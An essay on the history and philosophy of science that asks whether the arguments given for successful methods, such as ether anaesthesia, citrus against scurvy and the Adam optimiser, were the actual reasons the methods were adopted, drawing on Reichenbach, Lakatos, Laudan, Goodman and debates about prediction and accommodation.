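# Are the philosophical reasons given for successful methods the reasons they were adopted?

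## Three questions about a method that works

People who use a successful method in science, medicine or engineering can usually give a general argument for it. Sometimes that argument is why they adopted the method, and sometimes it came after the method had succeeded for other reasons. A textbook may well present both cases the same way. Telling the two cases apart is a problem in the history and philosophy of science, and it now also arises with the techniques developers use to train AI systems and keep them safe.

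A *method* is a repeatable way of investigating, building or training something, such as random allocation in a medical trial. A *rationale* is a general argument for why a method is good. Some rationales are arguments from the method's results, and others are accounts of what makes it work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* makes much the same distinction between methods and the values and justifications behind them, but describes the boundary as fuzzy.

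General anaesthesia is a convenient case because it plainly works and specialists still disagree about how. On 16 October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, had a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital inhale ether vapour, and a surgeon then made an incision a few inches long near the man's jaw. The patient said afterwards that it had hurt, but only as if someone had scratched his skin with a hoe. The next day another surgeon cut a fatty tumour from a woman's arm under ether, and she reported no pain. Three weeks later the same surgeon used ether again when he amputated a girl's leg above the knee.

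The *adoption question* is why people took up the method, and for ether the answer is fairly simple. Henry Jacob Bigelow wrote in *Insensibility during Surgical Operations Produced by Inhalation* (1846) that medicine had long wanted a way to lessen the pain of operations and now had one. He was a surgeon at the hospital and had watched ether work, and Morton told him of more than two hundred similar cases. He guessed that patients woke so quickly because they breathed the vapour out again, but he had no theory of why it made them insensible. He wrote that its action was "not yet thoroughly understood" and concluded only that responsible people should control its use, which he counted as a point in favour of Morton's patent.

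The *mechanism question* is why the method works. Its answers came later and kept changing. In 1847 two German investigators, Ernst von Bibra and Emil Harless, found less fat in the brains of etherised animals and more in their livers, and proposed that ether dissolves fat out of the brain. *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia* (Perkins-McVey, 2026) shows that they looked at fat because chemists had already spent decades extracting fatty substances from brains. Around 1900 Meyer and Overton reported that anaesthetics which dissolve more readily in oily solvents are also more potent, which pointed to the fatty membranes of cells. But the correlation is only approximate, and *Inhaled Anesthetics* (2024) adds that some fat-soluble molecules have no anaesthetic effect.

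Researchers have since turned to proteins in nerve cells. Propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, is usually called "GABAergic", after the receptor for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, reviewed 310 laboratory studies to see whether such labels fit. Propofol reached half its maximum effect on the most common form of this receptor at a concentration of 5.44 micromolar. It needed only 3.13 micromolar on one nicotinic receptor and 4.19 on an ion channel named HCN1. They argue that anaesthetics work through many targets at once. Potency in a dish does not establish what happens in a brain, and Kale and colleagues note that results from mice lacking a particular gene sometimes conflict with those from the dish. The mechanism is therefore still in dispute, although more than 300 million patients undergo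 anaesthesia each year, according to *Windows to Consciousness* (2025).

The *warrant question* is whether we have good grounds to rely on the method. Watching a few operations was nearly enough to establish that ether relieved pain. Its safety was harder to establish, because some surgeons alleged that it led to bleeding, pneumonia and extra deaths. For *Anaesthesia in Surgery* (1848), James Young Simpson asked hospitals across Great Britain and Ireland for their results in amputations of the thigh, leg or arm. Of 302 patients who had ether, 71 died (23.5 percent), compared with 183 of 618 patients (29.6 percent) in British hospitals in the years just before ether. Simpson suggested that severe pain and shock are harmful in themselves, but otherwise set aside what he called the "theoretical question" of how insensibility could make an operation less deadly.

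His own tables show a weakness in the comparison. Amputation for injury was deadlier than amputation for disease, and injuries made up 37 percent of the earlier group but only 24 percent of the ether group. If the earlier death rates had applied to the ether group's mix of cases, about 28 percent would have died. The reduction in the death rate is then between four and five percentage points instead of six, based on fairly small numbers. That is still some evidence for ether, and it doesn't depend on any theory of fats or receptors.

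An answer to any one of these questions leaves the other two open. Surgeons took up ether in 1846, before anybody knew whether it killed patients, so their reasons would be the same even if Simpson's figures had come out the other way. A theory of brain fat cannot explain why Morton tried ether, because he had no such theory. A hospital could not use a complete map of propofol's targets to work out how many patients die under the drug. The questions are still connected in one way, because a well-tested mechanism can add to the warrant for a method, especially where nobody has yet counted results.

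### Timing, influence and truth

A *working reason* is a rationale that made a difference to people's adopting the method. A *later rationale* is one that somebody attached to the method after people had adopted it or after it had succeeded. An *idle rationale* was available before adoption but played no part in it. None of these labels implies that the argument is sound or unsound. An argument cannot have moved people who acted before it existed, but otherwise timing, influence and truth vary separately. The combinations that matter most are these:

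- Available before, influential and true: surgeons took up ether because it would spare their patients pain, and it did.
- Available before, influential and false: in 1800 a naval physician recommended crystals of citric acid against scurvy because he thought the acid in lemon juice was the cure.
- Available before, without influence, and possibly true: in 1839 a Glasgow professor named Burns wrote that losing a limb might do less harm to a patient whose nervous system was partly torpid. Bigelow's account of how ether came into use has no trace of the idea.
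- Attached afterwards and probably true: ether makes amputation safer as well as painless, as Simpson argued once hospitals were already using it.
- Attached afterwards and false: ether stupefies people by dissolving fat out of their brains.

Simpson quoted Burns's argument in 1848 in support of ether, and valued it all the more because Burns had written with no such practice in view. An argument that played no part in a method's adoption can thus later become a rationale for it. A later rationale can also give people who come to the method late a reason to adopt it. Some of the hospitals that answered Simpson had not yet tried ether, and some of his correspondents strongly opposed it. Simpson's figures could influence these later decisions, though they could not have influenced Morton's. Anyone who gives "the reason" for a method therefore has to specify whose adoption they mean, and when.

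Truth is also more complicated than the list suggests. Meyer and Overton found a real correlation, but the explanation built on it turned out to be inadequate.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers have an older pair of terms for part of this. Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, pointed out that real thinking is vague and skips steps, even in very good scientists. He held that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, should leave the description of real thinking to psychology and instead supply a chain of steps that would justify the conclusion. He took Rudolf Carnap's phrase *rational reconstruction* for this kind of account, which shows the logic of a result but need not follow the events that led to it. When a mathematician finds a theorem in one way and presents it in another, the finding belongs to the *context of discovery* and the presentation, more or less,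 to the *context of justification*.

Reichenbach concluded that nobody can fault a reconstruction merely because the actual thinking went differently. But if writers normally tidy up their reasoning for publication, their published arguments are weak evidence of why they adopted a method.

On the most common reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the two contexts are two ways of approaching a theory, developing it and assessing its support. These can go on together, so they need not be successive stages. Other philosophers doubt the distinction itself. Thomas Kuhn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* describes him, thought that scientists choose between rival frameworks partly by judging which one has more promising work ahead of it. His predecessors had treated that sort of judgment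 as part of discovery, and so outside rational justification. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that the two contexts cannot be separated.

Adoption doesn't fit neatly into either discovery or justification. How Morton came to think of ether is a matter of discovery. But Bigelow's colleagues followed him because they had seen a surgeon amputate a leg without causing pain, which both persuaded them and gave them good grounds for using ether. The reasons people adopted a method may turn out to be good evidence that it works.

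### Having a reason and believing for that reason

In epistemology, Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, distinguishes justified belief from belief that is merely justifiable. A belief is merely justifiable when a person has good enough reasons for it but has not connected it to them in the right way. The missing connection is the *basing relation*, which holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief.

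The standard puzzle comes from Keith Lehrer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets it out. A lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards and believes his client is innocent of the last of eight murders because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a long, complicated argument that shows the same thing, and he can see that the argument is right. But like everyone else, he badly wants one culprit for all eight killings, and only his trust in the cards can overcome that wish. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, holding that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if he believes it solely because of the cards.

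The disagreement is about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On causal theories, the reason has to produce the belief or keep it in place. Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory also counts a reason that *would have* caused the belief if the actual cause had been absent. By that standard, the lawyer's belief does rest on his argument. A working reason fits the causal view better, because it must have made a difference. An argument that would have persuaded surgeons, had they needed persuading, is therefore not a working reason.

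The basis of a belief can also change over time. On some causal theories, a person may acquire a belief first and only later come to hold it for a particular reason. A surgeon might have started using ether in 1846 to spare patients pain, and continued using it in 1850 because of Simpson's mortality figures. In that case the later rationale helps sustain the practice, though it had no part in starting it.

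Some causes of a belief are not the believer's reasons. In an example from *Epistemic Reasons II*, a brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into a woman's head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Methods also spread through causes like this. Bigelow understood that Morton had ceded the use of his patent to the hospital, which helps explain how the surgeons there could go on using ether but is not an argument for using it. The adoption question can therefore have a true and complete answer that contains no rationale.

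### Extending a method by its rationale

A mistaken account of why a method works may do no harm while people use the method as they always have. The account starts to matter when people want to change the method or apply it to a new case, because they then rely on what they think makes it work.

Pure nitrous oxide, another early anaesthetic, made patients unconscious but also turned them blue, obstructed their breathing and caused convulsions. Anyone who thought lack of oxygen caused the unconsciousness had a reason to keep air out of the apparatus. But *Nitrous Oxide Protoxide Of Nitrogen Laughing Gas Part 3* reports that a Dr Hewitt studied mixtures of the gas with air and with oxygen, and found that patients could be anaesthetised without the signs of suffocation.

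Scurvy is the more instructive case. The Scottish physician James Lind was recommending citrus fruit and lemon juice for the British navy by the middle of the eighteenth century. They work because they contain vitamin C, which the body needs to maintain its connective tissue, as *Do Certain Flavonoid IMPS Have a Vital Function?* (2021) explains. Nobody in 1800 knew of vitamins, and Thomas Trotter, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800), credited the acid. The fleet wanted a form of lemon juice that would keep in any climate on the longest voyage. A London supplier made citric acid crystals, which Trotter understood could be sold for less than the juice. If the acid cured scurvy, the crystals should cure it too, and Trotter vouched that they equalled the freshest fruit. But citric acid is a different compound from vitamin C and does not cure scurvy.

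The acid theory was actually a reason for recommending the crystals, whatever part it had played in the navy's adoption of lemon juice. Trotter also had seven years of records on the health of the fleet, which were good grounds for trusting the juice. They supported the crystals only if the acid was the active ingredient, and records of men drinking juice could not show that.

A hundred years later the favoured chemical explanation had reversed. *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900) reported that Professor A. E. Wright blamed scurvy on too much mineral acid in the food and recommended lactate of soda to restore the alkalinity of the blood. Lactate of soda contains no vitamin C either. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) quoted a standard medical textbook that still named fresh vegetables and fruit as the one sure way to prevent the disease.

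## Whether a reason found later can justify a method

The acid theory of scurvy was a bad reason for buying citric acid crystals because it was false. It would have been just as bad if it had first persuaded the navy to adopt lemon juice. A true theory of scurvy, however late it came, would have been a good reason for choosing the juice. Cases like this suggest that a later rationale can justify a method. Philosophers who agree with this still disagree about where the justification comes from.

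### Setting origins aside

According to the simplest argument, a rationale found after a method has succeeded can support the method as well as the same rationale found earlier. Whether evidence supports a claim depends on the evidence and what the claim says, and how someone thought of the claim changes neither. Reichenbach relied on this idea when he separated real thinking from its reconstruction. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and mathematics, applied it to the history of science as a whole.

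Lakatos thought that every theory of scientific method divides the history of science in two. "Internal history" contains the decisions that the theory can explain as rational, and "external history" contains the rest, which he left to psychology and sociology. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, gives the example of inductivism, the view that scientists accept only what they have proved from facts. An inductivist can explain why Kepler concluded from Brahe's precise observations that planets move in ellipses, but not why scientists collect some facts and ignore others. Lakatos preferred whichever theory of method could explain more of the history as rational.

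Historians objected to how Lakatos handled facts that didn't fit his rational version of history. In 1971 he suggested telling that version in the main text and using footnotes to show how the actual history "misbehaved". He had treated the chemist William Prout this way. Prout held that the atomic weight of every element is a multiple of hydrogen's, and Lakatos depicted him as knowing that chlorine's weight was really 35.5 but insisting that it ought to be 36. Lakatos mentioned in a footnote that Prout in fact simply believed it was 36. Kuhn complained that this conception of history was "philosophy fabricating examples". Lakatos later called the footnote proposal an unsuccessful joke.

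Schindler replies that reconstructing a decision is different from distorting it, because a philosopher can identify the logic of a decision and still report the facts correctly. That seems right, and it rescues the argument about origins. Schindler also considers the change to Prout's story minor, but it matters if anyone uses the story as evidence. A chemist's success is some evidence that stubbornness works if the chemist knowingly held out against a measurement, but it is no evidence of that if the chemist had never heard of the measurement. A reconstruction can show that an argument is valid, but it can't count towards a record of success unless people actually did what it describes.

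### Success as the justification

Larry Laudan held that a method's record of success is its whole justification, a view he called *normative naturalism* (Sankey, 1996, *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*). Karl Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses, for example, tells scientists to avoid hypotheses introduced only to rescue a theory from a particular difficulty. Laudan thought the rule left out its purpose and should read in full, "If you want theories that run a high risk of refutation, avoid ad hoc hypotheses." On this view, a rule of method amounts to a claim that a certain means leads to a certain end, and scientists can test it like other claims about the world.

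The test has to compare methods, because a rule recommends one method over others. Simpson's comparison of amputations with and without ether is a test of this kind. If a method has achieved an aim more reliably than its rivals, and such differences tend to last, people with that aim should use it, regardless of when anyone thought of a rationale for it.

The usual charge against this argument is circularity. To test a rule of method you need another rule about what counts as a good test, and that rule needs testing too. Laudan tried to stop the regress with a principle he labelled R1, under which, if actions of one kind have consistently promoted an aim in the past and rival actions have failed to, we should assume that the same will hold in future. But R1 is itself a rule, and the obvious evidence for it, that reasoning this way has worked before, supports it only if R1 is already acceptable.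 John Worrall, who defended fixed principles of method against Laudan, thought that every chain of justifications ends with someone insisting on a principle without justifying it further.

Sankey answers that R1 doesn't have to be beyond all doubt. Philosophers who disagree about most other rules can accept R1 and use it to settle their disagreements. Anyone who rejects it has also given up learning from experience. A sceptic can keep asking for a further justification, but no science supplies one. This answer is good enough for a surgeon choosing between two techniques, who doesn't need to meet the sceptic's standard either.

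Other critics accept that rules can be tested but raise different objections. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, argues that standards drawn from scientific practice depend on which practice we study. She accepts the resulting relativism but denies that it prevents us from discussing whether science is rational. Doppelt, in *The Naturalist Conception of Methodological Standards in Science*, objects that Laudan explains poorly why scientists actually embrace or challenge their rules. This part of the complaint is about why scientists adopt rules. Laudan could concede it and still be right about what justifies a rule, since a rule can have an excellent record that none of its early users knew about.

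R1 has a more practical weakness. It refers to actions "of a particular sort", and a record of success doesn't show which sort that is. Trotter's records fit "giving men lemon juice" and "giving men citric acid" equally well, so R1 could support giving either more juice or citric acid crystals. To choose, the navy needed either a trial of the crystals or some reason to think that one ingredient mattered. The record was supposed to make that kind of rationale unnecessary.

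### Adjusting rules to practice

Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), invented a purer case of the same difficulty. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The record therefore fits both the expectation that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the expectation that they will be blue. Nobody takes the second expectation seriously. Goodman's explanation was that people have long extended "green" from old cases to new ones and have not done so with "grue".

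He gave practice a similar role in justification generally. We justify a particular inference by showing that it follows a rule we accept, and we justify the rule by showing that it produces inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are more willing to lose. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless, because we have nothing further to appeal to. On his view, a rationale can come later without being suspect. People reason in some way for years, somebody states a rule that matches most of what they do, and they then use the rule to correct the cases that don't match.

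One worry is that this only ratifies habit. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) that people can settle on bad rules. A gambler may believe that red is due after a run of black, and may accept the general rule behind his bets when somebody states it. His rule and his bets then agree, but he still loses money. Defenders of Goodman usually reply that the rule must also fit the gambler's beliefs about roulette wheels and the results of past spins. But checking a rule against past results is Laudan's kind of test, so the justification then depends largely on that test.

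The same worry applies to Lakatos, who proposed to judge theories of method partly by the verdicts of leading scientists. Newtonians kept Newton's mechanics although it could not account for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, so Lakatos concluded that a rule requiring them to reject it must be wrong. Schindler objects that inferring what scientists ought to choose from what they did choose amounts to "pulling normative rabbits out of descriptive hats". Lakatos did allow philosophers to overrule scientists sometimes, for example when a line of research has degenerated, but he left it unclear when they should. In 1977 Laudan himself relied on intuitive verdicts about famous cases. *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (2020) documents how he came to reject intuition as a basis for rules of method.

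### Whether successful scientists followed the rules

Lakatos, Laudan and Goodman all assumed that successful practice follows rules that somebody can write down afterwards. Paul Feyerabend attacked this assumption in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that scientists could benefit from breaking any rule of method in some circumstances, even the rule that theories should be logically consistent. His best-known case was Galileo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend thought Galileo prevailed partly through rhetorical deception and partly through striking applications of mathematics to simple mechanics. If scientists have broken every rule that philosophers later credited to them, and some of their greatest successes depended on doing so, then following those rules cannot explain why science succeeded, and a rationale based on them would justify a method that nobody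 used.

This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Galileo's case counts against a rule that is supposed to hold without exception, but Laudan claims only that following his rules reaches an aim more reliably than proceeding another way. A list of successful rule-breakers also leaves out the people who broke the same rules and failed. Feyerabend could answer that nobody knows in advance which cases are the exceptions. He wrote that "scientific achievements can be judged only after the event". But a rule with unpredictable exceptions can still be the best option available. His argument does give historians good reason to check, when a textbook credits a discovery to some rule, whether the discoverer followed it.

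### Prediction and accommodation

Someone who looks for a rationale after a method has succeeded already knows what the rationale has to explain. Philosophers have discussed this mainly for scientific theories. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if somebody designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that people already knew. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general theory of relativity, but the theory still predicted it in this sense because, on the usual account, Einstein didn't use the drift to construct the theory.

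*Predictivism* is the view that a theory gains more support from predicting evidence than from accommodating it. Simpson reasoned like a predictivist when he gave Burns's argument extra credit for predating ether.

Some predictivists have held that data cannot support a hypothesis that was built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports an argument by Ronald Giere that facts built into a hypothesis cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose you draw a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and 300 of the draws are black. You propose that about 30 percent of the tickets are black. You built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well.

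Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, contrasts harmless cases like this with dangerous ones. An average calculated from a class's test scores fits those scores only if it is correct. In a dangerous case, a study compared many infant experiences, including weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations would probably have appeared even if infant experience had no effect on these traits.

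It matters how easily someone defending a method could have come up with an equally convincing rationale that was false. For a popular method, this is often very easy. Lemon juice, for example, contains many substances, and anyone who already knew that it cured scurvy could have picked one and called it the cure.

### The overfitting argument

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain more exactly what can go wrong. Measurements contain errors, often called noise. A theory *overfits* when it matches the data so closely that it captures the noise along with the pattern. It then tends to do badly on new data, because the errors there are different.

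The standard illustration is drawing a curve through points on a graph. A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can pass closer to the points, but it is also more likely to follow the noise. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how accurately a family of curves will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k

The first term measures how probable the data are if the family's best-fitting curve is true, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the best straight line has two parameters and a first term of −20, while the best wavy curve has six parameters and a first term of −18. The wavy curve fits better, but it scores −24 and the line scores −22, so the line is the better choice for predicting new points.

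Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from the first part of a set of data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before she proposes anything, and her theory fits them. The argument for trusting Penny's theory more goes like this:

1. Since the data are noisy, even a good theory should not fit them perfectly.
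2. Penny cannot have fitted the noise in the later data, because she had not seen them.
3. If she had overfitted the earlier data, she would probably have predicted the later data badly. Her success is evidence that she didn't.
4. Annie's theory would fit all the data whether or not she had overfitted them, so its fit is no comparable evidence.
5. Someone who knows only this much should expect Penny's theory to do better on new data.

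The words "only this much" matter. How Penny and Annie reached their theories makes no difference if they propose the same theory, or if an observer can calculate the scores of both theories and compare them directly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the accommodator's methods fail to guard against overfitting.

Counting parameters is, however, an imperfect guard against overfitting. Statisticians have found that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data well. *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that this "benign" overfitting is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalise better. A close fit is therefore a warning sign, while the defect itself is poor performance on new data.

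Nobody can calculate an Akaike score for most rationales, because a verbal account of why a method works has no agreed number of parameters. Readers also rarely learn how many other accounts its author tried and dropped. They are usually in the position of the observer who knows only that Penny predicted and Annie accommodated. The order of events is therefore more useful for judging rationales than for judging curves.

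### What timing indicates

Patrick Maher supports predictivism with an example. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which show no obvious pattern, and then predicts that the next will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses beforehand in writing and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2^99, so she very probably has a reliable method.

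Marc Lange changed one detail of the case, making the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. If both people expect the alternation to continue, the one who predicted the tosses has little advantage over the other, even though the timing is the same as before. In the original case the successful predictions were evidence that some hidden pattern tied the tosses together, but in Lange's version anybody can see the pattern without them.

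Many philosophers have concluded that timing matters only as a sign of something else, though they agree less about what that is. Dellsén points out that accounts of justified belief generally leave out how someone designed the hypothesis.

Worrall thinks that whether a fact supports a theory depends on the logical relation between them. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can work it out from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only for someone who has other grounds for thinking that light is a wave. The apparent backward motion of planets across the sky supports Copernicus directly, because planets should appear to move that way if the Earth is itself moving and sometimes passes them. Ptolemy's astronomy needed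 extra circles to produce the same motion. Everyone had known about the motion all along, so timing can't explain why it supports the two theories differently. In *Philosophy of Science*, Worrall describes a similar contrast when one theory replaces another. Somebody has to adjust other assumptions to make the old theory fit an awkward result, while the new theory also predicts a further result, which observation then confirms.

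Peter Lipton thought that when a theorist fits a theory to a known result, there is reason to suspect fudging. Chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight in burning, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Anyone who sees how badly this proposal fits with the rest of chemistry can reject it without knowing when it was made. But people are poor judges of the changes they make to save their own theories, so knowing that a theorist had to fit a theory to a known result is a useful warning to everyone else.

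Eric Barnes looks instead at why a person endorses a theory. If a competent scientist commits herself to a theory before seeing certain evidence, she presumably has other reasons for it, and if the evidence turns out as the theory implied, it supports those reasons too. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes had made the related point that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some earlier knowledge behind it, and that if it was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing.

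Accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén argues that scientists with a hypothesis to defend may be tempted to manipulate or invent data that fit it, whereas nobody has that motive before the hypothesis exists. A rationale found after a method's results are in has this small advantage, but people selling the method may still have falsified the results.

A rationale fitted to a known success is therefore less well supported when its author had a lot of freedom in choosing it, not merely because it came late. Outsiders often have to guess at that freedom from the timing, but the author can address their suspicion by deriving a consequence that played no part in constructing the rationale. The acid theory had such a consequence, which the navy could have tested by trying the crystals on one ship.

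### Reasons that people give insincerely

A rationale can affect what people do with a method even if they don't believe it. The historian Quentin Skinner made this argument about politicians. Lewis Namier, an influential historian of politics, dismissed the principles politicians profess as rationalisations after the fact. Skinner, in *Moral principles and social change*, finds two claims in this view: that politicians' professed ideals are not their real motives, and that the ideals therefore play no part in causing what politicians do.

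Skinner argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Someone who wants to do something others find questionable has to make it look acceptable, which he can do by claiming to act on a principle they already respect. To be believed, he must then behave, at least where they can see, as a person with that principle would, and this rules out some things he would otherwise have done. The principle therefore helps to explain his conduct, although it was never his motive. Skinner's example is the merchants of early modern England, who described their business in the language of Protestant piety and then had to conduct it accordingly.

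The same could happen with a method. Suppose a hospital adopts a technique because it is cheap but tells its patients that it saves lives. Its managers will then find it awkward to stop counting deaths, and even more awkward to keep the technique if deaths don't fall. The stated reason may therefore determine how long the hospital keeps the technique, even though it played no part in the adoption.

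The strength of the effect depends on the principle. *More Theses on the Philosophy of History* remarks that Skinner often speaks casually of a "dynamic" relationship between principles and practice, and that relationship can be loose. If managers say they use a technique because it lowers the death rate, critics can check whether it does, but managers who say only that they care about their patients can go on doing almost anything.

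## How to tell the original reason from a later one

To identify a working reason, we have to find out what caused people to adopt a method. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that, in general, the reason someone acts on is also a cause of the action. The commentary *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* explains that he held this mainly because he saw no real alternative. Historians and engineers have several kinds of evidence, but some of it bears on whether the rationale is true, not on whether it led anyone to adopt the method.

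### Date of first statement

The date when someone first stated a rationale can show that it came too late to be a reason for adopting the method. But even a rationale stated early enough may have had no influence, like Burns's remark about torpid patients.

Dates can mislead because people often act on reasons they don't write down, so the earliest surviving statement of a reason may come years after the thought. When a paper announces a method and its rationale together, the date can't show whether the rationale led to the method or was added during the write-up. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) give examples from their own careers in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. An experienced colleague told Zachary Lipton early in his doctorate that his paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's depth. Jacob Steinhardt admits that one of his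 papers discusses mathematics with little relevance to the algorithm it proposes.

### Private records from the time of the decision

Letters, notebooks and minutes are also evidence of why a method was adopted. The best records show someone comparing the method with an alternative and giving the rationale as the deciding reason. They were written before anyone knew how the method would turn out, so its later success can't have influenced them. Such a record doesn't show that the rationale is true, since people can sincerely believe a false theory.

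Private writing isn't always candid, though. An inventor may be writing to a possible investor, and a committee may write its minutes to defend a decision it has already made. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating testimony as evidence that a source stated something, and then asking how likely the source was to state it under each rival explanation. For example, a president's adviser tells an interviewer that Congress agreed to negotiate a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. He would probably say this if it were true, but he might well say the same if the president's chief of staff had bribed members of Congress. His statement is therefore weak evidence unless the interviewer has grounds to trust him. Similarly, a historian can ask whether an inventor would have written much the same letter if he had chosen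 the method because it was cheap.

A reason's absence from a record can be just as hard to interpret. Two surgeons writing to each other may leave out a reason they both take for granted, and a committee member may not record in a diary what persuaded the others.

### Counterfactual dependence

If people would not have adopted a method without the rationale, the rationale probably influenced their decision. Nobody can rerun the decision, so the evidence usually comes from comparing similar cases. For example, doctors at two similar hospitals might hear of a technique in the same year, but only the hospital where they also hear the rationale adopts it.

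This test can miss a reason that contributed to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. The table would stay upright without the centre leg, or without the other four. Similarly, a hospital may adopt a technique both because it is cheap and because it saves lives, when either reason would have been enough. One remedy is to ask whether the hospital would have adopted the technique for the reason in question alone. But an argument can also pass that test if the managers ignored it and would have used it only if they had needed it. To tell these cases apart, a historian needs some record of what the managers considered.

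The test can also identify a cause that was nobody's reason, like the brain lesion that gave a woman groundless beliefs. For example, an elegant theory might get a technique into a well-known journal, where a hospital manager reads about it and adopts it for its price.

### Selectivity

A rationale is selective if it favours the methods that succeeded over the ones that failed. Selectivity matters mainly for the mechanism question, because a rationale that fits a failed method equally well leaves out whatever made the successful one work. It also matters for adoption, because an argument that favours ten methods equally may explain why people wanted a method of that kind, but not why they chose the one they did.

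The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning is roughly that no learning procedure does better than the others on average across every possible problem. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that researchers commonly use it to justify heuristic methods, which have no guarantees, although it doesn't rule out methods with guarantees. The theorem would also justify a useless heuristic just as well as a good one.

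To check selectivity, you need a list of failed methods, which people rarely publish. Some methods fail because of poor execution, so a rationale that favoured them may still be correct. Anyone who already knows which methods failed can also accommodate those failures by adding conditions to a rationale until it excludes them.

### Design details that only the rationale explains

A method sometimes has a burdensome or odd feature that would make no sense unless its designer believed the rationale. Such a feature is good evidence that the rationale was why the method was adopted, or at least why it took the form it did. It is much weaker evidence that the rationale explains why the method works.

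*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) studies neural networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of DNA. Engineers often justify the design of these networks by their receptive field, the span of positions that the filters can reach. They space out the filters' inputs to get the span they want, and the spacing would be hard to explain if they didn't care about the span. But many of these networks also contain normalisation layers, which use an average to rescale the network's numbers. If the average covers the whole sequence, every position gets some information about all the others, however short the filters' reach.

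Tian tested this on artificial data in which the labels rarely changed. A network whose filters reached only 9 positions labelled 96.7 percent of positions correctly. By Tian's bound, a method that uses only 9 positions could label at most 54.8 percent correctly, while the best possible score using all 4,096 positions was 97.6 percent. Nearly all the useful context therefore came through the normalisation. The normalisation supplied less of the context when labels changed more often.

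Design details can also mislead readers about why a method was adopted. Engineers copy features from earlier systems that worked, so a feature may reflect the beliefs of someone who had no part in the later decision.

### Survival after refutation

People's response when a rationale turns out to be false is evidence of whether they were relying on it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a similar idea about belief, a dispositional account on which, roughly, a person believes something for a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. By this standard, people who drop a method when its rationale turns out to be false were probably using it for that reason, and people who carry on as before probably were not.

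The Adam optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers during training, was introduced with a proof that it converges on a solution in a simple class of problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Yet *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant, AdamW, as long the dominant optimiser for the main stage of training language models. People who use AdamW evidently don't depend on the original proof.

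If people keep using a method after its rationale is refuted, that is better evidence about why they use it now than about why it was first adopted. By the time anyone refutes the rationale, they may have years of good results and no longer need it, even if it first persuaded them. They may also keep the method out of habit, or not have heard about the refutation. A refutation rules out one explanation of why the method works, but sometimes a corrected version of the rationale is true.

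### New successes derived from the rationale

If a rationale is true, people should be able to use it to work out things they didn't know. Good evidence for it is a successful prediction, made before the result was known, that doesn't also follow from rival rationales. Such a prediction helps show why the method works and gives more reason to use it in new cases. For example, Tian named in advance two cases in which the path through the normalisation should make no difference, and found no effect in either.

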